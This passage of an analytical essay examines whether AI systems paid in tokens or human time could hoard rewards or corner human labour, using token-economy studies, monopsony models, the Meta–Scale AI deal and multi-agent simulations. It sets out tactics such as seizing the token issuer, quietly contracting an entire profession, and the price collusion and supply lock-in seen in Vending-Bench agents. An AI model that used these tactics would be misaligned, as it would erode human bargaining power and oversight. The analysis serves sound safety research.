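The logarithmic curve is not a very good compromise. With 999 tokens, this AI hardly responds to an offer, yet it would still gamble on taking control if the odds were good enough. The result also depends on what the AI loses if it fails. An AI that could keep its first 1,000 tokens after a failed bid for control would try at any odds unless its wants were already satisfied.

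Humans would keep more bargaining power if the AI's want renewed itself. Suppose an AI wants up to ten tokens every month and cannot carry old ones forward, perhaps because they expire or decay. It would never have a use for a million tokens at once, and it would want more next month. But unless it trusts humans to keep meeting even these modest wants, it could try to secure its supply for decades ahead by gaining control of the issuer or of the people whose time it wants.

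### Savings and work in token economies

No experiments seem to have tested whether an AI works less for a human-only good once it has savings. The nearest human evidence comes from token economies, which are hospital wards, prisons and schools where staff give people tokens for doing tasks. People exchange the tokens for snacks, privileges and other goods at prices the staff set.

Research on psychiatric wards in the early 1970s reported a strong inverse relation between patients' savings and the work they did. The suggested remedy was to adjust prices and the goods on offer so that patients kept spending. Patients who work more also earn more, so one would otherwise expect the hardest workers to have the largest savings, which makes the inverse relation more persuasive.

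Tokens may not have been the main influence on patients' behaviour. In the 18-month experiment reported in *Symptom changes in chronic schizophrenic patients on a token economy*, one group earned tokens for appropriate behaviour, while a matched group on the same ward received tokens however they behaved. Both groups became much less withdrawn, and over twelve months of treatment the first group improved no more than the second. If tying tokens to behaviour makes so little difference on a ward, saved tokens are unlikely to make much difference there either.

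A prison project provides evidence against a simple savings effect. *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon* (Milan, Wood and colleagues, 1974) describes a token economy that ran for 338 days in one cellblock of Draper Correctional Center in Alabama. Inmates earned points for activities the staff wanted to encourage. They spent the points on cigarettes and snacks from a canteen, on entry to the television and pool rooms, and on time in the rest of the prison, which cost a point a minute.

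The canteen did not open for the first two weeks, and the men saved up for it. They spent heavily on the day it opened, and the average balance on the following Monday was about 30 per cent lower. But balances then climbed again and settled at about 2,400 points, roughly a week's basic earnings. This suggests that giving an AI more to buy may not, alone, reduce its stockpile for long.

A quarter of the inmates kept balances of more than a month's basic earnings but still routinely performed at a high level. The staff worried that men with so many points would come to care less about each day's pay, as the logarithmic curve predicts. They limited how much each man could carry over from week to week, but many points went into savings accounts exempt from the limit. Milan and colleagues had no time to test the change experimentally, so nobody found out whether larger savings would eventually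 have reduced work.

The high performers do not prove that savings are harmless. They may have had large savings because they worked hard, and they might have worked even harder without the savings. A better test would give the same person large savings in some months and none in others. The savings were also small compared with those that would matter for an AI. Even a man with a month's earnings saved had to think about the next month, whereas the AI with 1,000 tokens could ignore its pay for eight years.

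### When higher pay brings less work

If savings make an AI less responsive, paying it more could backfire. Some experiments suggest that higher pay can reduce work even before any savings build up. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) compared a rat and a human who each pressed a lever to earn alcohol. Both worked more as the reward per press rose from a low level, but less beyond a certain point, probably because a well-paid worker can get as much alcohol as it wants with fewer presses. The data cover only one rat and one person, and the curves are freehand sketches.

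The same review describes a very different group of workers, volunteers who lived for 98 days in a Toronto research centre where scientists were studying the effects of cannabis. They earned 2.50 Canadian dollars for each woollen belt they wove, and could weave as many as they liked. They averaged eight hours of work a day throughout the study, and some finished with as much as $5,000. Production rose by 36 to 91 per cent in each of the six groups, even as the volunteers accumulated money.

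Some of this increase probably came from practice at the loom, and the experiment did not compare people with large and small savings. Still, the contrast with the lever-pressers fits the idea that the range of wants matters. The volunteers could take their dollars home and spend them on almost anything, so they had no obvious point of having enough. In a pilot study for the same project, the volunteers went on strike halfway through and won higher wages. People with unlimited uses for money may keep working as they accumulate it, but they can also bargain for more.

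An issuer could use this by making its tokens redeemable for many different human goods. In *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) gave thirsty pigeons a choice of tokens for food, tokens for water and tokens exchangeable for either. The pigeons earned more of the flexible tokens than of the others. For an AI, flexible tokens would probably keep their appeal longer, but they would also be more worth hoarding and cornering. A wider choice of goods therefore moves the AI towards the linear side of the dilemma but does not remove the dilemma.

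Changing prices is not a safe fix either. Kagel and Battalio found that a sharp change in the relative prices of food and water could badly disrupt the behaviour of hungry and thirsty rats. The rats repeatedly spent less than their income allowed and lost a lot of weight, which economic theory did not predict. An AI might adjust better than a rat, but an issuer that relied on large price changes to control savings would need to check whether it does.

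### Why pigeons save tokens

Pigeons are useful here because experimenters can control exactly how much work it takes to earn and spend a token. In *Reinforcer accumulation in a token-reinforcement context with pigeons* (Yankelevitz, Bullock and Hackenberg, 2008), four pigeons pecked one key to switch on small lights, which served as tokens, and a second key to open an exchange period, when they could trade the lights for food. They could collect up to 12 tokens before exchanging them.

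The pigeons saved more as the number of pecks needed to open an exchange rose from 1 to 250, because saving spread those pecks over more food. If each token takes one peck to earn and opening the exchange takes 250, a bird that exchanges a single token makes 251 pecks for one helping of food, while a bird that saves all twelve makes about 22 pecks per helping. The pigeons saved less as the number of pecks needed to earn each token rose from 1 to 10, and markedly less when the lights no longer came on.

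DeFulio and colleagues found that the work required to open an exchange had the same effect with both food and water. The most recent experiment, *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* (Wan and colleagues, 2026), tested six pigeons and varied five conditions. Saving again depended on how much work it took to earn tokens and to open an exchange, and it also depended on how many tokens the birds received per payment. Giving them free tokens or changing the token price of food made less difference.

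These results suggest that an AI could build up a stockpile simply because tokens are awkward to spend. A committee that met only twice a year to redeem tokens would force every AI to hold up to six months' pay. Letting AIs redeem tokens at any time and in any amount would remove this reason for saving and make it easier for the issuer to notice an AI that was saving for some other purpose. We can't tell from the experiments how an AI with years of savings would behave, because a pigeon never had more than twelve tokens of one kind and had to exchange all of them before it could start earning again.

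An accident in DeFulio and colleagues' laboratory bears more directly on bargaining power. The pigeons had five minutes of free water after each session, and over several months the three birds under this arrangement left more and more sessions unfinished. The researchers then ended the free water, so the birds had to earn their daily supply during the session, and they completed every session. The free water available later had weakened the reward for working, much as a stockpile would. However, the researchers made the change to keep their experiment going and were not testing this question, so something else might have contributed.

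Kagel and Battalio defended using animals and hospital patients as subjects. They argued that economic behaviour would be a strange exception if its laws applied only to humans, and that such subjects are a cheap way to screen ideas before testing them more widely. But the first argument relies on continuity between species that share an evolutionary history, and an AI doesn't share it. Experiments with patients and pigeons can show that savings and outside supplies sometimes make pay a weaker incentive, but not how quickly an AI's wants would weaken, since that depends on how developers train it.

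### How one hoard can stop everyone else's trade

A stockpile can also affect AIs that have no savings, if they use the same tokens to pay one another. The best-known example of this kind of breakdown is the Capitol Hill babysitting co-operative in Washington, which had about 150 member couples in the 1970s. Joan and Richard Sweeney, economists who belonged to it, described its troubles in 1977. Couples paid each other in scrip, a private paper currency, and each piece bought a fixed amount of babysitting.

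Most couples wanted to keep some scrip in reserve so that they could go out several times in a row. At one point there was too little in circulation for everyone to do this. Couples stayed at home to save scrip, which gave other couples fewer chances to earn it, so they stayed at home as well. Many members were willing to babysit and many wanted an evening out, but few exchanges took place. The co-op tried a rule that members should go out more, but this didn't solve the problem. It then solved the problem by issuing more scrip, although it later issued too much and had a shortage of babysitters.

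Ordinary caution was enough to cause the breakdown, even though none of these parents wanted power over the others and no single couple held most of the scrip. The comparison with AI is stronger here than for the patients or pigeons, because the breakdown depends mainly on a limited number of tokens and a fixed price, and much less on the holders' psychology.

Suppose that a hundred AIs buy services from one another for one token per task. If 1,000 tokens are in circulation and each changes hands twice a month, the AIs can pay for 2,000 tasks a month. If one AI puts 600 tokens away, the remaining 400 pay for only 800 tasks, so 1,200 go undone even though AIs are willing to do them.

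Trade could recover if prices were free to fall. At 0.4 tokens per task, the remaining 400 tokens would again pay for 2,000 tasks. But the hoarder's 600 tokens would then buy 1,500 tasks instead of 600, so the fall in prices would reward it for hoarding. The issuer could instead create 600 new tokens and keep the price at one, which would restore trade for as long as the hoard stayed out of circulation. But the hoarder could then disrupt the market by spending everything, because 1,600 tokens would be in circulation for the same amount of work and prices could rise by 60 per cent.

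Missing rewards are harder to replace if they are hours of human attention. The co-op could print more scrip because its members still had free evenings. An issuer could also print more tokens that each promised an hour with a qualified reviewer, but it could not honour them all if reviewers had no more hours to give.

Hoarding can make the rest of the system look healthier than it is. The other ninety-nine AIs would be short of tokens and value each human payment more, so humans would temporarily have more bargaining power over them. An issuer who looked only at the average response to its offers could easily miss the one AI that no longer needed payment.

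## Buying up the human time and institutions that produce the rewards

A stock of rewards runs out unless its owner keeps earning, so an AI that wants lasting independence has a reason to spend its savings on whatever produces new rewards, which in many cases is people. Suppose an AI wants signed reviews of its medical research. Each review requires a qualified doctor, an hour of that doctor's attention, an agency that finds and pays the doctor, and a medical board that confirms the doctor's qualifications. An AI that controlled any of these could decide who else gets reviews, as long as nobody found a way around it.

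### Where one buyer could take control

If there were 300 qualified doctors, three agencies and one board, the AI could sign contracts with all the doctors, buy the agencies or win over the board. How long its control lasts depends on how quickly other people can replace what it has bought. An agency's former staff could set up a new one in weeks, but a new specialist takes a decade or more to train. The AI could slow replacement further by paying for most of the training places and requiring trainees to work for it afterwards.

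If the AI buys all the hours that a doctor can spare for reviewing, the doctor has no time for other customers, even without an exclusive contract. As with silver, the deliverable supply is what matters. Here it is the hours that qualified people could offer at short notice, which a count of doctors would overstate.

The board has the most power for its size. An AI that paid most of the board's fees could press it to tighten its standards until few doctors outside the AI's own pool met them. But a public board isn't for sale, and paying its members for favourable rules would be bribery, so control of the board would be the hardest to buy lawfully. If the reward is a token, its issuer plays the same role as the board.

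### What a dominant buyer pays

An AI that wants reviews for its own use gains from being the main buyer because it can pay less. When many buyers compete, a doctor who gets a poor offer goes elsewhere, so the fee ends up close to what one more hour is worth to a buyer. But a monopsonist, a buyer with market power, has to raise its fee to attract one more hour, and it then pays the higher fee on all the hours it was already buying.

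The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the buyer, e, which is the percentage by which the hours on offer rise when the buyer raises its fee by 1 per cent. At a fee of w, one more hour costs the buyer w(1 + 1/e) in total. The buyer stops hiring when this equals V, the value of the last hour to it, which gives

w = V × e/(1 + e)

With e = 2, the doctor gets two thirds of what the hour is worth.

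| Elasticity of supply to the buyer | Share of the hour's value that the worker gets |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 per cent |
| 1 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 83 per cent |
| 10 | 91 per cent |

Elasticity is low when workers have few other customers or find it hard to leave. An AI that bought up competing agencies would therefore lower the fee even if the doctors' skills and the AI's need for them stayed the same.

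The fee could be the AI's own work instead of money. Suppose several AIs each value an hour of human attention as much as three hours of their own work. Competition would push them to offer about three hours for one. A single AI facing a supply elasticity of 2 would offer only two, so humans would get a third less work for each hour of attention. This loss of bargaining power doesn't require a stockpile, because the AI still values the next hour as much as before.

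A monopsonist also buys less. If the elasticity of supply is 2 at every fee and each hour is worth the same to the AI, cutting the fee to two thirds of the competitive level reduces the hours on offer to (2/3)², or 44 per cent of the competitive amount. More than half of the hours that reviewers would have sold at the competitive fee go to other uses, so an AI that wants cheap reviews behaves differently from one that wants to keep reviews from others.

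This restraint disappears if the AI can negotiate with each doctor separately. It can then offer each doctor the lowest fee they will accept without raising anyone else's, buy as many hours as would be sold in a competitive market, and keep nearly all the gain. Doctors could use their own AIs to negotiate. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites bargaining experiments in which some AI agents secured much better deals than others, so a doctor with a weaker negotiator could still do badly.

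### Paying more to shut others out

An AI that wants to harm a competitor may pay more than it needs to in order to raise the competitor's costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that tries to ruin its competitors with low prices loses money now in the hope of recovering it later. Raising their costs can be profitable at once, because competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more. The strategy works even if they stay in business.

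Suppose an AI and a human-run firm sell similar diagnostic software. The firm needs ten hours of doctors' reviews to adapt each copy to a hospital, and the AI needs two. The AI puts half the doctors on exclusive contracts and leaves most of them idle, which raises the hourly fee for everyone from $100 to $160. The firm's cost per copy rises by $600 and the AI's by $120. If the firm passes on its full cost and the AI matches the new price, the AI earns $480 more per copy. If the idle contracts cost $2 million, the AI would recover that after selling about 4,200 copies.

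The strategy works here because the AI uses less human labour than its competitor. In 1968, the economist Oliver Williamson analysed a similar dispute, in which a small coal company accused large, mechanised mines of agreeing with the miners' union on labour costs that small mines couldn't afford. An AI will often need less human labour than its competitors, so it could gain from a general rise in the price of human time.

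The doctors earn more, so they have little reason to complain. Pay is a poor warning sign because fees fall when an AI uses its buying power to save money but rise when it uses exclusive contracts to keep others out.

### What happened when Meta bought into Scale AI

Scale AI organises people who label and rate the data that developers use to train AI models. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), its customers included all the major AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid around $15 billion in cash for 49 per cent of the company. The shares carried no votes. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on superintelligence but stayed on Scale's board. The Decoder's *Meta invests $14B in Scale AI, acquires 49% stake* (2025) cites a CNBC report that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks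 of a full takeover.

Rival laboratories reacted within days. Fortune (2025) cited reports that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave and that Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI were looking to pull back. Google had paid Scale $150 million in 2024, about 17 per cent of Scale's revenue, and had set aside $200 million for 2025, according to Verdict's summary of Reuters reporting. Competitors worried that Meta would learn from Scale what they were working on.

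OpenAI's case is less clear. Its finance chief signalled that it would keep working with Scale, but a second Fortune article (2025) reported a few days later that it was phasing the work out. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) noted that OpenAI denied that it was leaving to protect its trade secrets. BitDegree, citing Bloomberg, reported that Scale had supplied only a small share of OpenAI's data.

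Other suppliers seem to have filled the gap quickly. Greenbot's *Google ditches Scale AI over Meta ‘espionage’ fears*, again based on Reuters, reported that Google was moving work to Labelbox and Handshake, and OpenAI was already using a newer company, Mercor. Handshake's chief executive said demand had "tripled overnight", and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had a commercial interest in reporting high demand, but no major laboratory appears to have run short of human feedback. Google had also spent more than a year before the deal spreading its work among suppliers, so it already had alternatives.

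Scale and its workers were hurt the most. In July 2025 the company cut about 200 employees, or 14 per cent of its staff, and 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive blamed changes in demand and said the company had expanded too quickly. Jackson also mentions a security lapse that left clients' confidential training documents open on the internet, so the Meta deal may not have been the only reason customers left. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reported that pay for Scale's data workers fell from $50 to $20 an hour and that Mercor and Surge AI drew away workers and clients. Mercor also won one of Meta's own projects from Scale.

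Scale survived, and when it announced a new chief executive in July, with Wang now chairman of the board, it said it was gaining customers for both data and applications (Scale AI, 2026). But it has shifted towards large companies and government agencies. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reported dozens of job cuts in the team that serves leading AI developers, even though Forbes expected revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026.

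Meta had bought a large share of an agency, but many of the agency's workers could sign up with another one. An AI that bought agencies would probably face the same problem unless it could stop their workers from doing this. The case is a weak test of a deliberate corner, though, because Meta seems to have wanted Wang and better models, and there is no sign that it tried to stop other laboratories from hiring raters. Its competitors were also rich, and they left the agency because they knew who had bought the stake. A hospital that relied on one agency might take much longer to move, and it wouldn't move at all if it didn't know that the agency had a new owner.

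### AI agents that already hire people

AIs can already pay people for work, though there is little sign of them doing so on a large scale. The marketplace RentAHuman launched in February 2026 to let AI agents post tasks for people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings there on 20 February, 99 of them posted through software connections. People can use these connections too, so an AI didn't necessarily choose those tasks. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places at a median price of $25 and attracted 50,953 applications. Only 37 listings were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no places filled.

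By the end of May, most customers still seemed to be human. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. The customer was labelled human on 676 listings and an agent or bot on 72, which came from only 20 display names. Customers had cancelled 404 of the 779. The labels may understate the number of AIs, because in February Mehta and Deshkumar had found the label "human" on every listing that arrived through software.

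The company's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also says that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, according to *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). In one job, an artist trying out the site hired someone for $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired them.

RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Its services include comparing designs and collecting human data, so customers can buy people's judgement as well as their errands. So many people are competing for so few jobs that the often low pay isn't evidence of monopsony. The more obvious way for an AI to gain control is to buy RentAHuman itself, which could give it most of this small trade. YeckehZaare's searches of RentAHuman and a competitor, Human Pages, returned 981 records, all but one from RentAHuman. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and a third site,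 GoHireHumans, had four. However, Scale's experience suggests that the workers and customers might not stay after a purchase.

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, has let them hire people for more than one-off tasks. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the lead agent at the company's café advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs guarantees their pay and is their legal employer, so it can release them whatever Luna decides. An AI trying to put a whole profession under contract this way would need a company whose owners agreed to it.

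### Why an AI might pay in advance

Henry Thompson's *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that a sufficiently powerful AI might pay for human work even if it would rather take it and nobody could punish it, because it can't steal work that people haven't done yet. In the harshest version of the paper's model, the AI deals with humans only once, so it has no future relationship to protect.

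Humans move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. The AI then steals, trades or ignores them. Its payoffs have the order

S_a > E_a > I_a > s_a

The AI's payoff is S_a if it steals a large surplus, E_a if it trades, I_a if it ignores humans and uses its resources elsewhere, and s_a if it steals from people who have almost nothing. If humans produce a surplus, the AI takes it. Humans foresee this, so they produce only what they need and offer to make more if the AI pays first.

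The AI then has to wait for the goods, which reduces the value of trading to βE_a, where β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient AI. It pays in advance if this is at least as good as ignoring humans:

β ≥ I_a/E_a

If the four payoffs are 100, 60, 45 and 5, the AI will pay when β is at least 0.75. Humans have a reason to deliver after being paid, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

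Savings weaken this protection. If a stock of rewards raises I_a, the payoff from ignoring people, from 45 to 57, the threshold for β rises to 0.95, so an AI with β = 0.9 that used to pay will stop.

The model also conflicts with Bostrom's token scheme, which works best with an impatient AI. Thompson warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire by leading powerful ones to acquire resources in more harmful ways. An AI can't be both impatient enough for Bostrom's scheme and patient enough to pay in advance, unless some middle range of patience satisfies both.

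### When people sell their future hours

Payment in advance also gives the AI a claim on future work, which someone trying to corner human time would want. Thompson's model has no future deliveries to claim, because the good is zinc and the game ends after one delivery. A doctor who sells five years of reviewing in advance can't threaten to withhold next month's reviews, as a doctor selling month by month could. If most of the profession sells five years in advance, the AI has cornered the supply of reviews.

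The AI might be able to keep reviews from everyone else without paying the full fee for most of the hours. It could offer doctors a retainer of 5 per cent of their usual reviewing income for first call on all their reviewing time, and pay the full fee only for the hours it used. Doctors who could fill the remaining time with ordinary patients might accept.

Contract law gives people some protection. Courts in common-law countries generally won't order a person to do personal work, so a doctor who breaks a contract to write reviews for the AI may owe damages but doesn't have to write them. But courts will sometimes enforce a promise not to work for a competitor. That is enough for an AI that wants to deprive others of reviews, though it does little for one that wants good reviews itself, because the AI still can't compel anyone to write them.

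Exclusive contracts also make it harder to leave for a better customer. In another version of Thompson's model, people can move to a rival AI if the local one takes too much. The local AI gets S_a in the period when it takes everything and s_a in each period after people leave, or a steady T_a if it takes less and they stay. It restrains itself if

δ(S_a − s_a) ≥ S_a − T_a

where δ measures its patience from one period to the next. With S_a = 100, T_a = 60 and s_a = 20, it restrains itself when δ is at least 0.5. If exclusive contracts hold back enough people to raise s_a to 50, it does so only when δ is at least 0.8.

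Thompson also treats humanity as a single player, but a buyer has good reason to keep people from acting together. Suppose a competing AI would enter the market for reviews only if at least 100 of the 300 doctors were free to work for it. Doctors would earn $100 an hour with two buyers, but they earn $67 with one. The first AI offers each doctor a small bonus to sign an exclusive contract. A doctor who expects 250 others to sign gains nothing by refusing, because the competitor won't enter for only 50 doctors, so the doctor takes the bonus. If all the doctors reason this way, they all sign and each loses $33 an hour. *Naked Exclusion* (1991), by Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, describes the reverse case, in which a seller uses exclusive contracts to divide its customers. A doctors' association that bargained for all 300 could refuse the contracts, which would bring the doctors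 closer to the single player in Thompson's model.

Dividing the sellers is much harder if a competitor needs only one of them. Retaining 300 safety certifiers for two years at $200,000 a year each would cost $120 million, less than Google paid Scale in 2024 alone. But if a certificate is worth $50 million to a firm that the AI is trying to block, the last unsigned certifier can demand nearly that much to turn the firm away. Every certifier would then want to sign last, which could push the cost of the corner far above $120 million. The AI's best chance would be to sign them quietly, through separate companies, before any of them realised how few were left.

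## Whether AI agents accumulate and monopolise scarce goods

An AI might sign up a whole profession as part of a plan, or it might keep buying until little is left for anyone else. There are theoretical reasons to expect either. Since 2025, researchers have also watched AI agents compete for scarce goods in simulations. However, the goods were computing time, paid tasks, money and snacks, not things that only humans can supply.

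### Why resources are useful for almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in the late 2000s that an AI with almost any goal would try to acquire resources, because energy, computing power and money help with most things. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would compete with people for metal and land, without any hostility towards them, because it could turn both into paperclips. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, showed that such an AI would take everything if it were stronger than any human and always gained something from one more unit of resources.

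The argument applies less well to human-only goods. Steel and computers serve many goals, but a reward token is useful only to an AI that wants tokens or can pay others with them. An AI built to make paperclips would have no reason to collect Bostrom's cryptographic keys, but it might well hire all the safety certifiers if it needed certificates to open factories. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect an AI to corner human time or transferable tokens than tokens that work for only one AI. An AI would hoard that last kind only because its designers made it want them.

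Designers could try to limit the goal, for example by having an AI make exactly a million paperclips and then stop. Bostrom objected that the AI could never be certain it had counted correctly, so it might go on making paperclips or use ever more resources to check. How much this matters depends on how certain the AI needs to be. Suppose an AI's goal is to hold 100 valid tokens, and each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being void. With exactly 100 tokens, it has about a 37 per cent chance of reaching its goal. With 105, the chance is over 99.9 per cent, and the five spare tokens do no harm. The danger comes from an AI that would use unlimited resources to gain the last bit of certainty, or one that expects that the issuer might cancel every token at once. The second AI would have a reason to seek control of the issuer, because spare tokens don't protect against cancellation.

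### Why an AI might not create a stronger one

Gans, an economist, thought the difficulty of delegating might restrain an AI. In his model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and those with strength s own resources f(s). An AI that pays c(y) to reach strength y can take what all the weaker people have, so it chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

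For example, suppose f(s) is 100 at every strength. If c(y) = 80y², the AI does best at y = 0.625 and leaves the strongest 37.5 per cent of people alone. If power costs half as much, it takes everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve at something only by switching on another AI that specialises in it. To gain power, a paperclip AI would have to create an AI whose goal is power. The new AI would be stronger than its creator and would want the creator's resources. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the new AI on, because it would face the same control problem that humans face with the paperclip AI.

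The paperclip AI could try to give its creation the goal of handing over whatever it gathers. Gans doubts that this would work, because the creation could never be sure it had finished and so would keep gathering power. He leaves open a more serious objection, that if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, it doesn't need a specialist and the argument fails.

Even if Gans is right, his argument doesn't rule out corners. He concludes that AIs restrained in this way would get resources only through voluntary trade, so humans could not end up worse off. But a corner made entirely of voluntary trades can still harm outsiders, such as a firm that can no longer find a safety certifier. His reasoning is more useful on hidden holdings, because an AI that left its tokens with other AIs would have to trust them to give the tokens back, unless they were copies that shared its goals.

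Developers can also train an AI to pursue its goals differently. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes training language models in simulated markets, using a score meant to make them consider the harm they do to the whole market. Its agents undercut one another until they were selling below cost, the opposite of what a monopolist does. Language models don't automatically behave like the single-minded maximisers described in the theory.

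### Three agents and one GPU

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents, A, B and C, compete for one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Each agent had to complete a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, and its goal was to maximise its own profit. GPU time cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and earned $500 for completing it. The second stage cost $120 at the low price but $600 at the high one, which no agent could afford.

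An agent that had just finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A did this after its first stage, always moving C ahead of B, who was already next. C moved A up in four trials and moved B up in the other two. When the move was free, A and C tended to alternate until they had used all 20 cheap hours, and B could not finish. In some logs A wrote that it was making an ally, and in others that it was disrupting its competitors without losing anything itself.

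This looks like a small corner, but at least one job had to go unfinished, because the three together take 30 hours and only two could fit into the cheap period. If the agents had kept to the original queue, all three jobs would have completed the first stage by hour 18 and none could have afforded the second. A and C's alliance raised the number of finished jobs from zero to two. They jointly monopolised the GPU but didn't hoard it, since each used only the hours its own job needed. When Huang and colleagues charged $80 for the move, the alliance ended sooner and the number of monopolies counted fell. But A and C had already used 16 cheap hours, which left too few for B's first stage.

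In another of their tests, agents asked for more computing power than was good for them. Five agents shared a server with 20 units per round, and each could request between 2 and 8. If the requests came to more than 20, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)². If all five agents requested 4 units, each received 4, but if all five requested 8, each received only 2. Telling the agents to prioritise avoiding overload over their own results reduced the problem but did not end it. The agents could not save computing power for later rounds, so this was a failure to share rather than accumulation.

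In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) also studied a resource that agents couldn't store, using seven small, old language models. When the resource could serve only one agent at a time, demand exceeded capacity in about 92 per cent of rounds, yet the most successful group won 84 per cent of the time. This wasn't a monopoly either, because an agent won a round by staying away from the resource when too many others tried to use it.

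### Concentration that nobody planned

AIs can do many jobs at once, which could help a few of them earn most of the available rewards. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated an online labour market in which clients chose workers by price and reputation. They first ran it 20 times with 100 agents that acted at random. When agents could take more jobs at once, more of the work went to those with the best reputations.

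The effect was strongest when all the jobs needed the same skill. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything, was 0.70 with one skill and 0.24 with 64. Agents had a separate reputation for each skill, so more of them could find a niche when there were more skills. Since these agents had no strategy, the concentration came from the rules. An issuer that always gave the next task to the AI with the best record could make one AI very rich in tokens even if that AI never tried to accumulate them.

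Language models produced a less lopsided market. Eight of them competed with two simple programs for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds, and their success depended on earnings. Averaged over ten runs, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had the largest market share at 15.0 per cent, just ahead of GPT-5 at 14.2 per cent. Equal shares would have been 10 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B took the lead by bidding low, at about 55 per cent of the client's budget on the jobs it won. But no agent could do more than three jobs a round, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of these models would have taken over the market without that limit.

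### When agents control who gets the work

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) placed six agents in each of 24 small worlds for 25 days, using GPT models in half of the worlds and DeepSeek models in the rest. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost three a day plus a little each time it called its model, and shut down permanently at zero. New energy came only from three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Most agents were told to survive, but none were told to get rich or given an economic strategy.

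In six worlds, the agents elected one of their number to hand out the puzzles. In six others they held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Elected agents who controlled the assignments gave themselves more work than elected agents received under random assignment, and the difference was about three times as large with GPT as with DeepSeek. Energy became more unequal, but the longest period that any agent went without work was about a day and a half shorter than under random assignment, so the winners favoured themselves without excluding the others.

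The agents also gave energy away. Across these twelve worlds, they made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, compared with 944 units earned from puzzles. Thirty of the transfers kept a nearly exhausted agent going for another day.

Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which energy was only a number on the screen and running out had no effect. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to one, but the agents kept competing for puzzles. They made 36 promises of access and traded votes for work five times, and the longest exclusions lasted almost four days longer than in the matched worlds. This is the clearest case of agents pursuing a good that they no longer needed. If AIs treated human rewards in the same way, an AI with plenty of tokens might still try to control who received the next ones. However, developers train language models to complete tasks, so the agents may have pursued the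 puzzles for their own sake.

### Saving without a purpose

An AI can also accumulate money because it neglects to spend it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese tourist town with 100 agents, mostly using the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. In nine two-week runs, 20 agents chosen at random each received 5,000 rupees. Thirteen days later, 96.7 per cent of the extra money was still unspent. Human households typically spend between 20 and 50 per cent of a windfall.

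The agents were probably passive rather than greedy. They changed the prices of only about 0.3 per cent of menu items, even when an increase in tourism raised business revenue more than fourfold.

Short experiments may overstate how fixed such holdings are. Agents' wealth rankings correlated at 0.96 with their starting positions after two weeks, but at 0.75 in a single 26-week run. Using a different language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues compared, so the result for Qwen may not apply to other AIs.

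### Monopoly tactics in simulated businesses

Andon Labs tests AI agents in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which each agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The newsletter AIport reports that in one version, Andon Labs told the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

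Some agents tried to gain power over competitors by controlling their supplies. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to those desperate for stock. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor wholesale, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". These tactics come closer to cornering a market than anything in the other experiments. But the simulation had other suppliers, and neither report describes an agent that bought up most of the stock.

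The agents more often fixed prices together. This is collusion rather than a corner, because sellers can do it without accumulating goods. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

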